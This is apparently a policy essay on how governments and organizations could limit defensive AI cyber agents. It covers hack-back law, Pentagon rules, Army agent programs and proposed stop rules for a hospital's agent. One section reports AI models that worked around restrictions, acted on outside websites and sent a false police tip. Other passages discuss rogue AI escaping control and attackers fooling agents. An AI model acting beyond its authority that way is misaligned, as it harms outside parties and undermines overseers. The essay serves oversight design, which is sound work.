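Even though the attacker's agent comes to the decoy and runs the command itself, a company that used Pasquini and colleagues' counterstrike would probably be entering a computer without authorization under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because tricking an agent is not the same as getting its owner's permission. Georgia's booby-trapped archive worked in much the same way, and Denning and Strawser class that operation as a counterstrike. Pasquini and colleagues also call their counterstrike hacking back, and they kept their tests in controlled environments because of the legal and ethical problems.

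The machine may not belong to the attacker either. If the attacker were running an agent on the clinic's server, the counterstrike would automatically give the hospital control of that server before anyone had checked who owned it.

### AI against a rogue AI

Some researchers have considered much more drastic uses of defensive AI. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research institute, asks what governments could do about an AI system that had escaped human control and spread around the world. He considers shutting down the internet, disabling electronics with the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, and releasing specialized AI programs, some to compete with the rogue system for computing power and others to find and destroy it.

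Programs that hunt a rogue AI worldwide would have to enter a vast number of third-party systems without their owners' permission, as the Welchia worm did, and might escape control themselves. Kott's design avoids this by keeping agents within friendly networks, but a rogue AI would not stay there. Experiments on agents that block one server or trap one intruder are no evidence that a worldwide hunt would work.

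### What the Pentagon's rules cover

The main US policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". For the weapons it covers, the directive requires realistic testing and designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

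The Pentagon's updated directive on autonomous weapon systems leaves out cyber systems. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented it, said the department saw no need to add them because other policies governed their development and use, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). He believed the original 2012 version had also left them out.

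Some of the directive's requirements would suit cyber agents. An autonomous weapon must finish its task within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator. An agent following an attacker from one hijacked server to the next needs a similar limit. But removing the exclusion would not necessarily give senior officials more control, because the directive does not require them to review autonomous weapons that use nonlethal, nonphysical force against equipment. Deleting a program from the clinic's server would probably be exempt.

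Other rules still apply to military cyber agents despite the exclusion. Cyber Command would need an order before using one against the clinic's server, and it is not public whether any such order lets an agent choose its own target.

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, required the Pentagon to revise the directive within 90 days, by about September 3, and required a review every year after that. The memorandum does not specify whether the new version should cover cyberspace. As of early December, no revised directive appears to be public.

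Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) expected that the revision might relax the requirements for nonlethal or lower-risk systems while keeping people involved in lethal decisions. In a letter to the Secretary a week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid update could put American troops and allies at risk, and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the danger if it shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment over the use of force. This debate is mostly about physical weapons. If the revision covered cyber agents, many of them would be nonlethal systems, for which Small Wars Journal expected looser rules.

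NSPM-11 may affect cyber agents more directly through its general requirements, which apply to AI throughout the national security agencies. Officials must be able to monitor and correct AI systems, and commanders remain accountable for their lawful use. The memorandum also tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable or substantially change a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects a unit from losing its defenses during a fight. But if an AI company noticed its model misbehaving inside a military agent, it might be unable to stop the agent, so the military would need its own reliable way to stop it.

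### The Army's agent teams

Army Cyber Command is already putting AI agents on its networks. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) describes Task Force Lexington, which the command set up in April 2026 with about a dozen people. The task force began with agents for a few jobs, including data engineering and analyzing possible ways into a system. By October it had planned a Cyber Protection Team (a type of unit that defends military networks) made up entirely of agents.

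The agents first train and operate in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. People check their work, retrain them, and over time let them work on the Army's part of the Pentagon's network. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said it treats each agent like a new human operator who is "only allowed to do so much". The command loosens the limits as the agents learn.

Commanders likewise give more authority to junior officers who have proved reliable. A good record is less reassuring for an agent, though, because updating its model or instructions can suddenly change its behavior. The record also has to come from situations like those the agent will face next. Searching Army computers without trouble for a year doesn't show that an agent can recognize a clinic's server abroad.

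Eubank said that none of the agents had yet strayed, but the command has not published figures on their errors or completed tasks. Eubank also said that the limits draw on people's experience defending and attacking networks. That does not show that the agents carry out attacks, and the work Lawrence describes takes place on the Army's own network. The Army is separately buying a larger set of defensive agents through Project Griffin. It received more than 100 proposals and had narrowed the field to two companies by October.

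### Agents that went beyond their tasks

Lawrence notes that the Army is expanding its program amid concern about agents from leading AI companies that escaped human oversight and hacked outside organizations. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its own Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. Some of these websites were run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

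Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case in July, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. According to *Fortune*, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

These agents' tendency to work around restrictions is worrying for a defensive agent with a strong goal. They were not defending a network, however, and we can't calculate a failure rate from the incidents without knowing how many tasks went well. A defensive agent told to save the hospital's data might treat a ban on entering outside servers as another obstacle, and a written instruction offers weak protection against this. The design in *PocketAgents* is safer because the model has no direct access to the firewall and a separate program rejects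 any action that is not on an approved list.

If an AI company can take two months to discover and report what its own agent did, a hospital with a small security team could easily miss its agent's brief intrusion into a clinic's server. The clinic might notice the intrusion first and have no way of knowing that it was meant to help.

Stray agents also make it riskier to strike back automatically. A system like Mantis treats anyone who exploits a decoy as malicious. If an agent from a company's safety test strayed onto the hospital's network and exploited a decoy, the hospital's system could break into the AI company's computers.

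## What should a standing authority for defensive AI agents specify?

A standing authority should specify which systems an agent may affect, how much damage it may do, how long each action lasts, whom it must tell and what makes it stop. Governments have set limits of this kind for officers, contractors and investigators, and software can enforce many of them. The evidence so far supports letting an agent act alone on its own network when a mistake is easy to undo, and requiring a person for most other steps. That conclusion is an inference, because no government appears to have published a standing authority written for an AI agent.

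### Five existing sets of limits

| Term | PPD-20's emergency clause (2012–2018) | NSPM-13 (2018) | Japan's urgent-case rule | 2026 US private program | US cleanup by warrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An attack that threatens lives or lasting national damage, with no time to ask the president | Time-sensitive military operations. Exact conditions not public | Urgent risk of grave harm to people or property, with no time to ask the oversight commission | A company's proposal. The public text has no emergency route | Probable cause, and damaged computers in at least five judicial districts |
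| Decider | The Secretary of Defense or another department head | The Secretary of Defense, within limits the president sets. Further delegation not public | Designated police officers, or the military on the prime minister's order | Two program directors, in writing, for each operation | A federal magistrate judge |
| Permitted targets | No list. Officials must make reasonable efforts to identify owners | Not public | The computer sending the hostile traffic, whoever the attacker is | Foreign criminal groups that no state wholly operates. Some targeting rules not public | US computers that the warrant lists or describes |
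| Ceiling on effects | Nonlethal, and unlikely to have significant consequences | Not public | The minimum necessary. No list of forbidden effects | Unlikely to kill, seriously injure or amount to a use of force | The commands the FBI described to the judge |
| Duration | As long as the threat requires | Not public | No fixed period | Not defined in the public text | 14 days per warrant |
| Notice | The president, as soon as feasible | Congress, within 48 hours of a sensitive operation. Notice inside the government mostly not public | The foreign minister beforehand if the server is abroad, and the commission promptly afterward | The program's center, which must hear immediately if an operation exceeds its limits | Reasonable efforts to tell owners, sometimes after a delay |
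| Stop rule | None beyond the limit on duration | Not public | None specified. The commission can only make recommendations | The company must stop if it exceeds the approved limits | Authority ends when the warrant expires |

Cleanup under a warrant is the best model for an agent, because investigators can test one command beforehand and then let a server send it many times, as the FBI did with PlugX. The other arrangements rely more on officials to interpret phrases such as "minimum necessary".

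The stop rules are the least developed part of the table. The 2026 program has the most explicit one, but it depends on the contractor noticing its own mistake. An agent that has misidentified a server will not notice, so something other than the agent has to be able to stop it.

The White House's 2012 directive also called for standing procedures, approved by the president, for responding to persistent attacks. It included a milder category that the table leaves out, "nonintrusive" countermeasures. These could affect computers outside government networks, but could not involve unauthorized access and had to have the smallest effect that would work. An authority for agents could likewise treat entering a computer as a separate permission, rather than as a stronger form of blocking.

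### Where the comparison with human officers fails

Limits on targets and effects carry over well to AI agents. If a separate program enforces them, as in PocketAgents, the model cannot make an exception for itself, whereas General LeMay was prepared to. But the program can enforce only limits it can check. It can check whether an address belongs to one of the hospital's suppliers, but not whether disabling a server in another country is likely to provoke retaliation.

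Officers can work under vague rules because they often recognize a case that the rule's author did not foresee. An officer who entered the clinic's server and found an appointment book would probably stop and ask. A language model can recognize an appointment book too. But models were inconsistent in wargames, so an official would have to test the model's choice many times, including with slightly different facts.

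An officer who breaks the rules can also lose a career or go to prison. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, write that when an agent acts, responsibility is spread among its designers, operators, vendors and owners, and regulators may find that nobody made the decision. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes that an accountable person set the agent's limits in advance. That gives the person a reason to write the limits carefully, but it does not make the agent more careful. Personal liability does not fully restrain human operators either, since Canada gives immunity to CSE employees who act reasonably under an authorization.

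The number of actions may matter most. Cyber Command averaged about 22 missions a day in 2025. Agents working for many hospitals could easily exceed that, and nobody could study each response beforehand.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that human defenders need permission for many steps, such as stopping a process, removing a user or taking a service offline. If a night analyst at the hospital has to ask before shutting down the laboratory system, the hospital needs a good reason to let an agent do it without asking. Speed is a good reason only if the expected harm from waiting is greater than the expected harm from a mistake.

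### What researchers have proposed

Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023) interviewed 23 experts for *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, a joint report by research centers at Georgetown University and the Alan Turing Institute. They suggest setting an agent's autonomy according to how complex an action is and how much harm an error would do. An agent might need more proof of reliability before wiping a user's computer than before pausing a service. They leave open whether an emergency should widen an agent's authority and whether some actions should always involve a person.

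*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes a simpler test. The agent may act alone if the organization can reverse the action within a tolerable time. It needs approval for any other action, and must not act if there isn't time to get it. This test is easy to apply, but reversing a technical change does not always undo the harm. If the agent blocks a blood laboratory's network connection for an hour, staff can restore the connection, but the delay in test results may already have harmed a patient.

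*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) proposes a more detailed scheme, based on how self-driving cars may drive themselves only on certain roads and in certain conditions. It defines an agent's permission by the type of computer, the time, the sensitivity of the data and the response. In the paper's example, an agent may isolate an ordinary test machine but needs two people's approval to isolate a system that customers use.

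In a hypothetical case, an agent sees a program renaming files in bulk on an important server, mistakes this for ransomware and disconnects the server. Staff had approved the renaming as part of a data migration. The agent keeps a full log, a person can override it and the disconnection is reversible, but customers still lose the service for a while. The agent's permission should have taken account of the migration schedule.

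Kang and colleagues would widen the agent's authority in an emergency. Strong signs of ransomware, together with recent proof that the system's security checks are intact, could allow the agent to isolate machines that are normally off limits. This would help in a real attack, but an attacker could rename a few thousand files to make the agent shut down an important server. A safer rule would have the agent call a person sooner in an emergency, without expanding the list of machines it may isolate.

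Yazdinejad and colleagues, who use power grids as their example, combine a list of permitted actions with thresholds for calling a person. In simplified form, the agent must call someone or reduce its own authority if

*t* > *T*, or *c* < *C*, or *r* > *R*, or *x* > *X*,

where *t* is the time taken, *c* the agent's confidence, *r* the estimated risk and *x* the estimated effect on outsiders. The capital letters are limits set in advance. The difficulty is that *c*, *r* and *x* are estimates. An agent that mistakes the clinic's server for a criminal's may put the effect on outsiders near zero. Yazdinejad and colleagues partly solve this by also requiring a person whenever an action affects another organization's network, which does not depend on the agent's estimate. Their treatment of decoys is less clear, because deception appears both among the permitted automatic actions and among the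 reasons to call a person.

These proposals also require a person who can intervene. Kang and colleagues would measure the probability that a qualified person can override the agent within a set time. If the hospital's on-call engineer answered 18 of 20 surprise tests within five minutes, the estimate would be 90%. Even a perfect score on this five-minute test would not make it safe to rely on the engineer to stop an irreversible action that the agent can complete in ten seconds. Kang and colleagues also want at least two independent ways to halt the agent, and would suspend its authority if staff failed a drill in undoing its actions.

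None of these schemes has a record of use in real attacks that would show how well its limits work. Kang and colleagues tested theirs only on hypothetical scenarios.

### Attacks staged to provoke a response

An attacker who knows what triggers the agent can set it off deliberately to cause harm. The attacker could forge the blood laboratory's address on junk traffic and get the agent to cut the hospital off from its own laboratory. Requiring a completed two-way connection before the agent blocks an address would stop most such tricks, but not an attack through one of the laboratory's own computers. If the agent could also strike back, the attacker could route an attack through a foreign ministry and start a dispute between two governments.

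People fall for such tricks too, but an attacker can practice on a copy of an agent. Lohn and colleagues warn that agents running on the devices they protect would be easy to steal and study, and that attackers might deceive them in ways that would not fool a human. A trick that works on one copy may then work at every hospital that uses the same agent. High accuracy against ordinary attacks is therefore weak evidence that an agent will withstand attacks designed to fool it.

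Deception also makes proportionality harder to judge, and even a better model would lack information about what the clinic stood to lose. The person writing the authority can avoid the problem by allowing only effects that would be acceptable no matter who owned the server. This rules out deletion on the clinic's server but usually permits a short block on the hospital's side, if the authority exempts essential suppliers.

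### What 99% accuracy would mean

Suppose, for illustration, that agents at many hospitals respond 10,000 times a month and correctly identify the machine sending the attack 99% of the time. They would then hit the wrong system 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 times a month.

But a correctly identified machine can still belong to an innocent owner, as the clinic's does. If *N* is the number of responses, *a* the accuracy and *s* the share of correctly identified machines that are third-party systems, the number of responses that hit an innocent owner's system is

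*N* × [(1 − *a*) + *a* × *s*],

assuming that every wrongly identified system also belongs to someone innocent.

| Accuracy | Wrong system | Innocent owner, if 10% are third-party systems | If 50% are | If 90% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 1,450 | 5,250 | 9,050 |
| 99% | 100 | 1,090 | 5,050 | 9,010 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 1,009 | 5,005 | 9,001 |

Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% prevents 90 wrong identifications a month. But if half the attacking machines are hijacked, the same improvement reduces the number of responses that hit innocent owners by less than 1%. Better detection can't protect the clinic, because its server really is sending the attack. Protecting it would require a gentler response or knowing who owns the machine.

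It also matters whether the errors are independent. If they are, about 95% of months would have between 80 and 120 errors. Suppose instead that every agent runs the same model, and that in one month out of a hundred, on average, a faulty update makes all of them wrong, causing 10,000 errors. The long-run average is still 100 errors a month, but the other 99 months have none. The first year would have an 89% chance of being free of errors, so a clean trial year would prove little. Real errors would probably fall between these extremes, for example if every agent misread the same backup service and a hundred hospitals lost it together.

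*Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) suggests that three differently built agents could vote on each action. If each agent is wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. If all three share a tenth of their errors, the figure rises to about 12, and if they share all of them, it is 100, the same as for a single agent. Three agents built on the same language model would probably share many errors.

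A cap on the number of actions limits wrong responses even when all the agents make the same error. Ten thousand responses a month is about 14 an hour. If a single control limited the agents to a combined 50 an hour and someone noticed the fault after four hours, the agents could have made at most 200 wrong responses by then. An attacker could use up the cap by triggering false alarms, so the agents would need a way to reach a person quickly when they hit it.

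The harm depends heavily on which response the agents use. If each of the 100 wrong responses is a block that expires after 15 minutes, the total loss is 25 hours of connection. Suppose instead that the agents delete data, half the attacking machines are hijacked systems belonging to third parties, and 2% of deletions on innocent owners' machines destroy something the owner can't restore. Then about 101 owners suffer a permanent loss every month. With blocking, most owners of hijacked machines would notice nothing, because the block only stops their machines from reaching the hospital.

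### Draft terms for the hospital

The terms below are inferred from these proposals and past operations, and their numbers would need testing. They assume a private hospital in the United States, which can't give its agent legal powers the hospital lacks.

| Rung | The agent may do alone | A person must approve | Barred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Block the clinic's server for 15 minutes, renew the block while hostile commands continue, and isolate infected office computers | Blocking a listed supplier, keeping a block for more than an hour, or disconnecting systems used in patient care | Changing the settings of medical devices |
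| Decoys | Send the attacker's traffic to decoys that staff have already tested | Creating a decoy that a nurse could mistake for the real records system | Tricking an attacker's agent into sending its keys or opening its machine |
| Beacons | Use files that raise an alarm inside the hospital's network | Placing files that report their location after a theft, once a lawyer has agreed | Beacons that copy files from, or change anything on, an outside computer |
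| Seizing a domain | Collect evidence and draft a request | Sending the request to a hosting company, a registry or a court | Taking control of a domain without its owner's consent or a court order |
| Entering the server | Look up public records to find who runs the server, and draft a warning | Contacting the clinic, and helping its staff if the clinic consents | Entering without consent |
| Deleting or destroying | Nothing | Advising the clinic's staff on how to remove the attacker's program | Any deletion by the agent on an outside computer |

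Some terms would apply on every rung:

- The agent acts only when a hospital computer shows signs of an attack and a second record, which the attacker can't easily alter, confirms them.
- It may start no more than 20 blocks an hour before a person has to approve more.
- It alerts the on-call engineer at its first action and records every step in a log that it can't change.
- It stops if the engineer orders it to through either of two separate channels, if the log fails, or if a ward reports losing a service. Existing blocks then run until they expire, so an attacker can't lift them by disabling the agent.
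- The authority expires after 90 days, and immediately if anyone changes the agent's model or instructions.

On the night of the attack, the agent could block the clinic's server and isolate the infected office computers within seconds. If the attacker came back through other hijacked devices, the agent would keep blocking them until it reached its cap. The engineer could then limit the hospital's network connections to a short list of known partners or, with a senior doctor's agreement, disconnect systems used in patient care. A colleague could call the company hosting the clinic's server.

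Under these terms, if disabling the clinic's server were the only way to stop the wiping and nobody at the clinic or the hosting company answered, the hospital would lose data that a more aggressive agent might have saved.

A government unit could have broader authority if the law governing it allowed. For example, an official might authorize an agent for 14 days to send a tested stop command to any machine infected with one particular program, in countries that had agreed to this. That would closely resemble the PlugX cleanup. A person would still have to decide what to do about an unfamiliar server, because the unit could not have tested the command on it.

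### The case for wider authority

The best argument for more authority is that attackers don't wait for permission. The Modern War Institute describes an attack in which AI did the reconnaissance, found weaknesses and stole passwords faster than any human team could, while people stepped in at only a few points. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) warns that AI able to run campaigns lasting months could arrive within years, before many defenders are ready. A defender who has to ask before every step may always respond too late to such an attacker. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* adds that organizations would in practice drop an approval rule they could not follow at machine speed.

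Delay can have serious consequences. RUSI describes a cyberattack in Britain that led to more than 800 cancelled operations, thousands of delayed appointments and a national appeal for blood donors. Private security companies identified the group responsible within days and mapped its command servers, but British law did not allow them to disrupt the servers.

This is a good argument for fast action inside the hospital, where an agent can isolate a machine before the wiping spreads. It is a weaker argument for letting an agent enter outside servers. In the British case, the companies took days to identify the group, so an official would have had time to review a proposed operation. The law was the obstacle, and it could be changed without removing the human decision. Lohn and colleagues point out that large transfers take time and that even automated attackers may move slowly to avoid detection.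 Some attacks leave no time for review, and for those a tested command approved in advance would be safer than a general permission to strike back.

### The case for staying on one's own network

The opposite argument is that an agent should never affect anything outside its own organization's network. The hospital chose to use the agent and can accept the risk of its mistakes, but the clinic had no say. The rule is also easy for software to enforce and for an auditor to check, and it does not depend on the agent's judgment about who owns a server.

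An agent confined to its owner's network can still do harm. A hospital's network includes the systems that keep patients alive, so a wrong disconnection could do more damage than a wrong deletion on some outside machines. The draft terms therefore require a person's approval before the agent disconnects systems used in patient care.

Confinement also means the attacker can still use the clinic's server against other hospitals. Sharing its address would help them block it, but if the address were wrong, every agent that trusted the warning would repeat the mistake. So each agent should look for signs of an attack on its own network before it blocks an address that another hospital reports. Blocking the address would still leave the attacker in control of the server, so someone would have to persuade the clinic or its hosting company to act, or obtain legal authority to intervene.
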